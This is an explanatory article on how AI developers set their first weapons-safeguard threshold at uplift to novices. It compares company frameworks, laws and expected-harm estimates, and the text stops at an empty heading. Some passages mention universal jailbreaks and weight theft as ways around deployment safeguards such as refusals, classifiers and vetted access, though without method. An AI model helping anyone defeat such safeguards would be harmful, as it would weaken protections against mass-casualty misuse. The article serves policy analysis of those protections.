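# Uplift to novices as the first trigger for weapons safeguards in AI safety frameworks

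## What a novice trigger is

A novice trigger is an AI developer's advance commitment to put stronger safeguards around a model once it can give people with little relevant training significant help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and most other companies building the most capable general-purpose models have adopted some version of this commitment.

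The rule is part of a longer document that the industry calls a frontier safety framework. In it, a company names the few kinds of very large harm its models might contribute to, explains how it will test for the abilities behind them, and commits to particular measures if the tests give certain results. The first frameworks date from late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that autumn, OpenAI followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and by mid-2025 more than a dozen firms had similar documents. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but laws now partly cover them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion text showing how its practices align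 with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

AI safety frameworks have an if-then structure. A developer sets a capability threshold in advance and says which stronger safeguards are due if a model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that deciding both early lets a developer avoid adding safeguards long before they are needed or rushing to add them too late. A framework can set several thresholds for the same danger, each at a higher level of capability. The first weapons tier is the lowest weapons threshold that brings in stronger safeguards. If a developer defines that tier by how much a model helps novices, it has a novice trigger.

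### OpenAI's wording, taken apart

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. In this definition and the rules attached to it, OpenAI specifies who gets the help, which weapons are covered, what the help is compared with, how much help counts, and what the company must then do.

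The text dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework for reasons related to hacking, not biology, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version as the source of the company's thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 17 November, still has separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capability.

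OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This excludes both trained virologists and complete laymen, though someone who once took a few laboratory classes would seem to qualify. Other developers word it differently, but the definitions share the idea of a person with at most basic technical training and no specialist experience in the field that the weapon draws on. The novices OpenAI has in mind are non-state actors, because the danger it attaches to the High threshold is more frequent terror attacks by such actors. Government weapons programmes, which have their own experts and budgets, are a different problem.

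The trigger covers only known threats, meaning those that already exist and that scientists have described, so the novice's task is to reproduce one. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can help experts with the most dangerous novel threats, which somebody would first have to devise, or if, connected to the right equipment, it could carry out the whole production of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved. In practice, biology dominates. OpenAI says biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it uses biological tests as the indicator for both. The High threshold excludes nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI has moved them to a list of subjects for further research because, it says, the necessary expertise is classified and fissile material is hard to get.

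The baseline is whatever the comparison group is allowed to use. OpenAI uses "counterfactual" to mean that it subtracts what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT. If a novice could get the same help today from a rival company's chatbot, the help still counts, because that chatbot did not exist in 2021. Developers disagree about which year to choose and whether to fix one at all.

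OpenAI describes the amount of help as "meaningful" and gives no number. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) surveys the member firms' wordings as of that May, all of which qualified the help with "significant", "meaningful", "material" or a similar term. The Forum concedes that developers therefore have to use their own judgment, and that outsiders will find it hard to compare companies' findings.

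Before a High model reaches outside users, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse that meet its High standard. It must also protect the model with security controls of the same standard while the model is still in development. OpenAI can keep developing a High model, but says that at the Critical level it will suspend further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. So a novice trigger, at least in this version, sets conditions on release but does not normally prevent it. By July 2026 such releases had become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in biology and chemistry, including the fastest and cheapest.

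To decide whether a model has reached High, OpenAI first runs every model in scope through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached High. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can commission slower and more expensive work, such as questioning by outside experts or laboratory studies. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence rather than relying on a single score and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI does not insist on proof. When it launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

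### Two kinds of safeguard

The safeguards fall into two groups. Deployment safeguards apply while a model is in use. Security safeguards keep people from stealing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves.

A recent release shows that deployment safeguards are separate from a model's underlying ability. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. The two differ in when they refuse and who may use them. On one set of questions about biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. OpenAI gives GPT-Rosalind-6 only to approved organisations, which must show a legitimate life-science purpose and restrict access to authorised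 staff.

OpenAI sets out three lines of defence in the framework: refusal, vetted access and monitoring. To stop malicious users from getting dangerous help, OpenAI trains the model to refuse and hardens it against attempts to persuade it otherwise. Vetted access limits that help to people OpenAI has reason to trust. For monitoring, automated classifiers (smaller models trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers) scan the traffic, block what they can and pass doubtful cases to human reviewers, who may ban the account. A developer doesn't need all three defences for every route to harm, as long as one or more of them closes it off.

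OpenAI wants to know what an attacker could extract from a model, so it tries to measure the model's ability without refusals. On that same set of questions, GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% correctly, just under the indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, to allow for ability that safety training might be hiding, the score rose to 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model passed the threshold on three of four tests, Infobae reports, and OpenAI kept it at High.

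Security safeguards are more ordinary measures, such as strict limits on which employees can access the weights, strong authentication, separated networks, logging, round-the-clock incident response, and outside audits. They matter because all the deployment safeguards run on the developer's side. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other machines without monitoring or vetting, and can retrain it to stop refusing.

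### What "uplift" means

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the AI model than with the stated baseline. There are two ways to express it, and they can leave very different impressions.

Suppose that 2 in every 100 novices who attempt a difficult laboratory task succeed with the internet alone, and that 4 in every 100 succeed when they also have the model. The success rate has doubled, though 96 in every 100 novices still fail. If $p_0$ is the success rate at baseline and $p_1$ the rate with the model, the ratio $p_1/p_0$ is 2 and the difference $p_1 - p_0$ is two percentage points.

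The ratio and the percentage-point gain differ most as measures of uplift when the baseline chance of success is low, as it is generally expected to be for novices and weapons. A rise from 2 in 10,000 to 20 in 10,000 is a tenfold uplift but a gain of only 0.18 percentage points. A rise from 40 in 100 to 42 in 100 is a larger gain, at two percentage points, but a ratio of only 1.05.

Which reading to use depends on the purpose. The difference gives the number of additional successes to expect. If $N$ people try, the model adds $N(p_1 - p_0)$ successes, which is 20 for a thousand attempts in the first example. To find how much more frequent a rare event will become, we need the ratio. OpenAI describes the danger behind High as a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks, without specifying which of the two it means. Both readings recur in disputes about the trigger, and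 people who seem to disagree about what a model can do are sometimes only quoting different ones.

### Why the line is about ability when the worry is harm

Developers fear mass casualties. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A threshold could be written in those terms, and the Frontier Model Forum lists this kind of "risk threshold" as one of four options. A company would set an unacceptable level of risk, such as a given yearly probability of an attack that kills more than a thousand people, and act when a model raised the risk above that level.

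This measures the right thing, but nobody knows how to do it reliably. The company would have to estimate how many people want to carry out such an attack, how many of those would try, how many the police would catch, and how far the model changes each figure. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from records of how often components fail, but AI developers have no such records, and the numbers they do produce often come from asking experts.

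A compute threshold is at the opposite extreme. It is set by the processing power used to train the model, which a developer can calculate before training starts. But it indicates little about a model's biological capability. It treats two models trained with the same computing power alike, even if one can provide far more information about pathogens than the other.

Companies have found two options workable between risk thresholds and compute thresholds. With an outcome threshold, the developer describes a scenario, such as a non-expert using the model to make a biological weapon, and judges how much the model would contribute to it. Meta's framework takes this approach, but it is difficult to write scenarios that are realistic and comprehensive. With a capability threshold, the developer names an ability and tests the model for it. The Forum calls this a compromise, less direct than a risk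 threshold but far easier to measure, and a better guide to danger than compute. Capability thresholds have become the most common type for biology. OpenAI's framework reserves its closest tracking for dangers that the company can create or adopt tests for.

The boundary between the last two types is blurry, and the High threshold falls on it. Read literally, the threshold requires that the novice become able to create the weapon, which takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge. The routine tests before a launch are narrower, and OpenAI calls them proxies. They show whether a model can supply the information and troubleshoot the laboratory steps, and OpenAI then has to infer what a real novice would do with that help.

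The Frontier Model Forum notes that information alone may not get anyone past practical obstacles such as finding a laboratory or acquiring dangerous materials. It concludes that developers should use the threshold mainly to decide whether further risk assessment or safeguards are needed. On this view, crossing the threshold is a reason to take precautions, and a developer can announce that a model has crossed it without claiming that an attack has become likely.

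Precautions also have drawbacks, and the trigger will sometimes fire when the model's help could not have led to serious harm. Developers could have set the first trigger at help to trained biologists, who face fewer of the practical obstacles, or waited until someone without training had done the laboratory work with a model's assistance. They chose help to novices, based mostly on tests. Is that the right first trigger?

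## How developers came to set their first weapons tier at novices

Developers began with criteria that applied to users of any skill level. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for stricter safeguards once a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. A model could do this by spreading dangerous abilities to more people, making attacks cheaper or enabling new methods of attack. The definition specified no skill level, so a model that sped up a professional weapons scientist could have met it as easily as one that coached a student.

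The models of that year mostly answered questions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the 2026 rewrite of the policy, describes them as essentially chat interfaces. Its example of the original if-then rule is a model whose biological skills could help someone create dangerous weapons. If the danger comes from a person asking a chatbot questions, it depends a good deal on who that person is and what they already know.

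The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, graded models from Low to Critical. A Medium model gave existing experts meaningfully better help towards a CBRN threat than the tools of 2021 did. A High model either let an expert develop a novel threat or let anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course, create a CBRN threat. A Critical model would let a person create a known threat with no further training. OpenAI said it would release only models that it rated Medium or lower with its safeguards in place.

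This was already close to a novice trigger. But OpenAI's scale had a lower rating for models that helped only experts with known weapons, and that rating did not block a model's release.

### Novices get a threshold of their own

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it used "AI Safety Level" (ASL) for both models and their safeguards. The new version used ASL only for safeguards and set separate capability thresholds for when the company had to adopt stricter safeguards. The weapons threshold was CBRN-3, which triggered the ASL-3 safeguards. As the Frontier Model Forum summarises it, a model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with "basic STEM backgrounds" (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons.

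In its assessment, Anthropic assumed that novice attackers had funding and up to a year to spend on the project, and lacked only specialist expertise at the outset. It compared what they could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. In March 2025 it added a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, which already have expert teams.

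While relaxing a security rule two months later, Anthropic gave a reason for treating CBRN-3 as a problem of novices. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the danger at CBRN-3 comes from many people getting access to a model without its safeguards. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board, than through theft of the weights. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights therefore make little difference to the risk, and Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to hold against sophisticated insiders. The choice of threat actor directly affected the safeguards, because one stolen copy of the model would have mattered much more if Anthropic had written the tier around a small team of experts.

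Google DeepMind went the other way, from defining actors by skill to defining them by resources. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, had one biological threshold for models that could help non-experts with known threats and another for models that could help experts with novel ones. Version 2.0, of February 2025, had a single CBRN threshold, for a model that could significantly assist a "low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.1, published as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), refers to "low to medium resourced actors".

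Google's first weapons tier is only loosely a novice trigger, because it is defined by resources rather than skill. A trained microbiologist with an ordinary salary and no institution behind her would fall under Google's wording but not Anthropic's, while a rich layman would fall under Anthropic's but not Google's. The two definitions will usually agree, since most novices whom developers worry about probably lack both resources and skill. Google's reason for the tier is also more general than Anthropic's. Google identifies the main foreseeable routes by which a model could lead to severe harm, and sets each threshold at the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need for one of them.

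Amazon and Meta published frameworks in early 2025. Amazon's tier covers models that give expert-level, interactive instruction enabling a "non-subject matter expert" to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". The help must add materially to what other publicly available research and tools offer. The phrase "non-subject matter expert" excludes only people who know the subject, so an accomplished physicist with no knowledge of biology would count as a novice. But a model that helped amateurs succeed only occasionally would not reach the tier, because the framework requires them to do so "reliably".

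Meta defined its threshold through scenarios rather than capabilities. In one, small cells of people with low or moderate skill gain enough scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological workflows. In another, they can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. Like Amazon, Meta included a reliability requirement, which brings the threshold closer to real harm and makes it harder to show that a model has reached it.

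In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its beta framework with the version still in force. It dropped the Low and Medium levels and narrowed High to novices and known threats. Help to experts with novel threats now counts only at Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. According to OpenAI, a High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while a Critical one introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Helping novices fits under High because it lets more people make weapons that already exist, rather than creating a new kind of weapon.

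One of OpenAI's criteria for deciding which categories of danger to track also supports this choice, though only indirectly, because OpenAI does not apply it to individual tiers. The harm must be "net new", meaning that it was not possible with older tools at that scale, by that kind of actor or at that cost. Meta has the same criterion, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its list. A novice who succeeds in making a weapon is a new kind of actor. Expert teams could make known weapons before language models existed, so a model that helps them adds less that is new, unless it makes the work much cheaper or larger in scale.

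### What the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed on

By May 2025 the frameworks were similar enough that the Frontier Model Forum described an emerging consensus. In its biosafety brief, the Forum compared the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found slight variations on a single threshold: whether a model could significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum also drew on discussions with academics and government officials.

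The Forum reports that its members fully agreed only on the importance of measuring uplift to low-skilled actors who want to develop biological weapons. Several firms also wanted to know when models would help people with doctorates, perhaps in small groups or modest state programmes, to build something novel or highly dangerous. The Forum gives the example of a model that helps a trained biologist design gene-editing experiments more efficiently, and accepts that such a model might also cross a critical threshold. The consensus on testing for uplift to novices does not imply that they are the greater danger.

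The Forum also defines the threshold somewhat loosely. A model crosses it if its specialised knowledge, troubleshooting or instruction meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker would traditionally need. Under OpenAI's definition, the help must enable the novice to create the threat. A model that saved a novice three months on a project that still failed would meet the Forum's definition but not OpenAI's.

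The Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough, and says an assessment of real-world feasibility should cover the whole chain of production, including protections unrelated to AI. It also recommends reading the novice threshold alongside other biosafety thresholds.

The six frameworks have common origins and similar wording, so their agreement is weaker evidence that novices are the right place to start than six separate analyses would have been. The companies read one another's documents. OpenAI notes that its reporting practice parallels Anthropic's and borrows from Meta's criteria, and Google says the broader discussion of such frameworks informed its own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion text of May 2026, traces part of its approach to a proposal for responsible scaling policies by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.

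### Microsoft's ladder

Microsoft's framework fits the consensus less neatly. In the Forum's table it has three levels above Low:

- Medium: the model gives some assistance to an existing expert, with doctoral education in a related field, who wants to develop a known CBRN threat.
- High: the model gives a meaningful uplift either to an expert working on a novel threat or to a "medium-skilled actor", for instance someone with a STEM education, working on a known one.
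- Critical: the model meaningfully helps an expert with a novel threat that is highly dangerous, or makes it significantly easier for someone with little skill to produce and use a known one.

Microsoft's levels place experts at the bottom and the least skilled people at the top, which looks like the opposite of a novice trigger, but part of the difference is vocabulary. Anthropic's novice, who has an undergraduate science degree, is Microsoft's medium-skilled actor, and OpenAI's novice, who has a basic relevant technical background, is at least close to it. Microsoft's High level therefore covers much the same case as the other companies' first tier. The low-skilled actor at Microsoft's Critical level has even less training, and OpenAI's beta framework also placed such a person at Critical.

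The rest of the difference comes from what the levels are for. Microsoft orders its levels by how bad it would be for a model to have each ability. A company that orders its levels by trigger starts with the ability that should first require it to act. The two orders can differ because a company may decide that the first ability to appear is too minor to justify any new safeguard.

Microsoft would rate a model Medium if it made a trained microbiologist somewhat faster at reproducing a known agent but was useless to everyone else. OpenAI would leave it below High, in the same band as a model that adds almost nothing to what a search engine provides. Microsoft's Medium rating therefore gives some warning before a later model reaches High. A single novice trigger gives no such warning unless the developer also watches the test scores below it.

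Microsoft and OpenAI also differ at the top of their scales. Microsoft rates a model High if it meaningfully helps biology graduates and Critical if it walks people with no training through the whole process. OpenAI rates both models High, unless the second can also help experts with highly dangerous novel threats or run the production by itself. OpenAI's scale has no separate level for models that let anyone make known weapons.

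Microsoft and OpenAI also disagree on substance. Microsoft puts easy access to known weapons for low-skilled people on the same level as highly dangerous novel weapons in expert hands. OpenAI ranks the novel weapon higher, arguing that it could cause millions of deaths and that society would have few safeguards against it. Microsoft's ranking makes more sense if a known agent could do comparable damage once many people could make it. Both rankings are defensible, but neither determines when safeguards should begin.

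Severity levels are harder to apply than a single threshold because developers must judge each boundary separately. Microsoft's wording goes from "some assistance" to "meaningful uplift" to barriers that fall "significantly". It is already hard to test whether a model has crossed one such line, and it would be harder with three. Ranking the levels also does not determine which one should trigger stronger safeguards. If Microsoft chose Medium, help to experts would trigger them, while choosing High would put its trigger at about the same point as other developers' triggers.

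### The revisions of 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy again in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. The version in effect from 8 July has two weapons thresholds, which Anthropic's safety documents label CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns weapons that already exist. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate STEM degree, to create or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Unlike CBRN-3, CB-1 does not cover radiological or nuclear weapons.

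CB-2, which Anthropic rewrote in May 2026, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it by replacing the scarce human expertise that a well-resourced team now needs to make a novel weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. The company has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. The old CBRN-4 threshold was about state programmes instead.

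That leaves a gap between the two thresholds. A model that helped ordinary biologists reproduce a known weapon, but was not much use to people with a first degree and could not replace a world-class specialist, would reach neither threshold as worded. The gap closes once the model can help people with a first degree, because the CB-1 safeguards apply to general users whatever their training. It therefore matters only if models become useful to biologists well before they become useful to novices.

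The bigger change was to the commitments attached to the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. For CB-1, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, controlled exemptions for trusted users and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks. Its recommendation to the industry is more ambitious. Developers should be able to argue convincingly that access to the product or stolen weights will not make individuals or fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for CB-1 but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

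It explains the change as a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one careful company paused while others went ahead with weak protections. The novice threshold means mostly what it did before, but the 2026 policy is best read as setting out a plan and a recommendation, where the 2025 text set a condition.

Google's April 2026 revision added a "tracked capability level" below its existing threshold, for harm described as significant but not severe. Both levels involve low to medium resourced actors, whereas Microsoft's levels vary both the actor and the harm. Google applies its process for developing and reviewing deployment safeguards at both of its levels, in proportion to the risk. Only the higher one, CBRN uplift level 1, requires a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level.

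For level 1, Google also recommends a grade of security for the model's weights. It reasons, much as Anthropic did the year before, that the actors who gain most from the model are unlikely to be skilled thieves, so the grade need not be the highest. The recommended grade adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to a basic standard from RAND, a research institute. Google measures uplift against a baseline with no generative AI, so other companies' models do not affect whether its own model reaches the threshold. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account that other companies' models are similarly capable and less well guarded.

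Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the renamed second version of its document, gives its first chemical and biological outcome as the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to "low and moderate skill actors". Meta says the abilities that would contribute to this outcome include doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and the ability to summarise technical material for non-experts. Two further outcomes are high-skilled groups reproducing high-impact weapons and high-skilled groups developing novel ones.

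These outcomes range from helping novices to helping experts, but Meta does not treat them as successive tiers. It rates a model High if deploying it could substantially contribute to any of the scenarios, and a High model needs safeguards before release. Help to a well-resourced expert group can therefore trigger safeguards before any novice benefits. Of the companies covered here, Meta comes closest to having a trigger that does not start with a particular group.

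OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the High definition word for word as Tier 2 of its CBRN scale and makes the neighbouring tiers more concrete. Tier 1, where no new threshold has been crossed, includes models that give experts minor uplift, and even models that offer step-by-step guidance or point out common failures unprompted. At Tier 2, talking to the model is like talking to a specialist, and a non-specialist gets troubleshooting help that would be hard to find on the open internet or in manuals. The difference is roughly whether a novice can act on the information without an expert to interpret it.

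The wordings below are the latest published versions for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Those for Amazon and Microsoft date from the Forum's May 2025 comparison.

| Developer | Who receives the help | What the help must lead to | Baseline in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 (July 2026) | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon | None stated |
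| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 (April 2026) | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Meta, High (version 2) | Low and moderate skill actors, or high-skilled groups | Any one of the listed threat scenarios | None stated |
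| Amazon, in the Frontier Model Forum's table | A "non-subject matter expert" | Reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon | Other public research or tools |
| Microsoft, High, in the Frontier Model Forum's table | A medium-skilled actor, or an expert | A known threat for the former, a novel one for the latter | None stated |

### What the laws ask for

Lawmakers have left companies to decide whether to focus on novices. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. One way a model can do this is by providing expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The law does not specify the skill of the person receiving the help, so it covers experts and novices alike. SB 53 does set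 a baseline by excluding information that is publicly available in similar form from sources other than AI models.

The law also requires large developers to publish a framework explaining the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose such a risk. Developers may set several tiers and decide where to put them, so a company could comply with a first tier based entirely on uplift to experts.

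New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar definition. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, that a model caused or materially enabled in certain ways, including through the creation or use of a CBRN weapon. The June text didn't specify a skill level either. When the governor signed the act that December, she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

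The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to mentioning novices. It lists CBRN attacks and accidents among the risks that signatories must assess, and OpenAI follows its language closely. The risk can arise because a model significantly lowers "the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or because it significantly increases the impact they can achieve. Barriers to entry matter most to people without expertise, so the first condition is something like the novice trigger, while the second applies just as well to experts. The code treats the two equally and leaves signatories to define their own tiers.

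OpenAI uses the same sentence about novices in its own Preparedness Framework and in the document it wrote for regulators. In the framework, the sentence is meant to prevent harm to thousands of people, while in the regulatory document severe harm starts at more than 50 deaths. An attack that kills 60 people takes less skill and material than one that kills thousands, so more of the attacks a novice might manage would count as severe under the legal definition. OpenAI has not changed the tier's wording to account for this.

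## The argument from the number of potential attackers

The frameworks give only brief reasons for putting the first weapons tier at novices. Anthropic's chief executive makes the case more fully. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), starts from the idea that killing on a very large scale takes both motive and ability, which he draws from an essay that the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote 25 years earlier. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting, Amodei says, but probably can't release a plague. The argument for starting with novices has four steps:

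1. Very few people have both the wish to kill thousands of strangers and the skill to make a weapon that could do it.
2. One reason is that the skill takes years of training, which few violent people begin or finish.
3. An AI model that is open to everyone could supply much of the skill without the training.
4. The number of people with both the wish and the skill would then grow, even if nobody became more violent.

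Amodei pictures the person who could release a plague today as someone with a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Such a person is unlikely to want to kill huge numbers of people for no benefit, so he thinks ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. This would be partly because people in crisis seldom finish a doctorate, and partly because the training gives people a career they don't want to throw away. Training is also slow, so a grievance may fade before the person has the skill to act on it.

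The number of people able to make a biological weapon may be much smaller than the number with biology degrees. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that access to knowledge was the main barrier, and that civilian training in biology does not translate easily into weapons work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make a biological weapon even though its lead scientist was a virologist with a doctorate.

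Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, set out the third step two and a half years before Amodei's essay, when GPT-4 was new. He distinguished language models from biological design tools, which developers train on biological data to design proteins and other biological agents. He expected language models mainly to give more people access to existing capabilities, because they can combine scattered knowledge, adapt it to beginners, and raise points that beginners didn't know to ask about. He thought design tools would mainly raise the limit of what skilled people can do. A novice trigger concerns wider access, while thresholds such as OpenAI's Critical mainly concern the raised limit. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time and asked for careful studies of how much language models add to what people can already find on the internet.

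If the four steps hold, the largest group of potential attackers is the one to worry about. Amodei doesn't think this is true of every danger from AI. He worries most about the strongest actors when the danger is a seizure of power, because a group has to overcome everyone else to succeed. When something is much easier to destroy than to defend, weak actors can do the damage too, and there are far more of them.

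### Attempts, chance of success and harm

The argument is easier to check when it is written as a sum. For any group of potential attackers,

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the harm that one success does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this formula to compare the companies' thresholds. They calculate expected harm for each type of attack with and without AI, and add up the differences.

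Take some invented numbers. Suppose a country has 30 million people with basic scientific training and 30,000 experts, and that every year one person in a million in each group tries to make a biological weapon. That gives 30 novice attackers a year and 0.03 expert attackers, or one expert roughly every 33 years. Suppose that a novice has a 0.01% chance of success and an expert a 10% chance, and that a success does the same harm whoever achieves it. Then the expected successes per year are:

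- novices: 30 × 0.0001 = 0.003
- experts: 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003

The novices outnumber the experts a thousand to one, but each novice is a thousand times less likely to succeed, so the two groups pose the same risk. A model that doubles either group's chance of success adds 0.003 expected successes a year. The number of novices is therefore not, by itself, a reason to start with them.

The reason is that novices' chance of success can rise much further than experts'. An expert who already succeeds one time in ten can improve at most tenfold, whereas a novice who succeeds one time in 10,000 could in principle improve ten-thousandfold. If a model raises the novices' chance from 0.01% to 1%, they succeed about once every three years instead of once in more than 300. Even if every expert attacker succeeded, there would be only one success about every 33 years.

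Suppose a group has $N$ potential attackers, each with probability $p_0$ of causing harm $h$. A model that raises this probability to $r p_0$ adds $N p_0 h (r-1)$ to expected harm. If two groups start with the same $N p_0 h$, the same ratio $r$ adds the same expected harm for both. So the case for putting novices first depends on a much larger ratio for novices than for experts, and a modest uplift spread over millions of people doesn't establish it.

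That condition is demanding compared with what companies had measured when Amodei wrote. He reports that, as of mid-2025, Anthropic's tests suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. In the invented example, tripling the novices' chance adds only 0.006 successes a year. Amodei was mostly concerned about future models. He thought models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of producing a weapon.

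### An estimate with real populations

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, applied the formula to one kind of attack, in which a lone actor or a group of up to five people starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He supposed that a future AI system would enable ten more in every hundred science and engineering graduates to make a virus in a laboratory, and would also help with planning the attack. The table gives his central estimates without and with that system. The last column is the product of the other three, and leaves out attackers who get caught.

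| Group | People | Could make a virus in a laboratory | Would try in a given year, per million | Attempts by capable people, per thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory doctorate | 150,000 | 20%, rising to 40% | 0.3, unchanged | 9, rising to 18 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 6, rising to 132 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1%, rising to 1% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 | 2, rising to 40 |

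The 150,000 biologists' share of attempts by capable people falls from about half without the AI system to about a tenth with it. Most of the additional attempts come from graduates without that specialist training. These figures fit the pattern that Amodei describes.

The result depends heavily on the size of the uplift to each group. If a model doubled every group's ability without changing how often people tried, it would add nine capable attempts per thousand years among the biologists, six among the graduates and two among everyone else. Biologists would still be the largest source of capable attempts. In Righetti's scenario, novices overtake them because he assumes an elevenfold rise for graduates and only a doubling for biologists. He does not claim that any existing model has such an effect.

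To estimate how many attempts would cause epidemics, Righetti allows for attackers whom the authorities stop and for releases that fail to spread. With the AI system, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower median estimates of the yearly chance, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. All of them were very unsure. Righetti's own 90% range for the chance with the AI system runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals his central estimate without the system.

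New data is unlikely to narrow that range soon. Anterola and colleagues point out that for cyberattacks, researchers can use records of real breaches to correct a wrong estimate. For biology, researchers can observe none of the three terms, because there have been effectively no sophisticated attempts, nobody has seen a modern attack succeed from start to finish, and the harm is hypothetical. The formula is still useful for finding out which assumptions the conclusion depends on. For a novice trigger, the important ones are how often people would try, whether experts are less inclined to try than others, and whether a novice would see the project through.

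### How rare are attempts?

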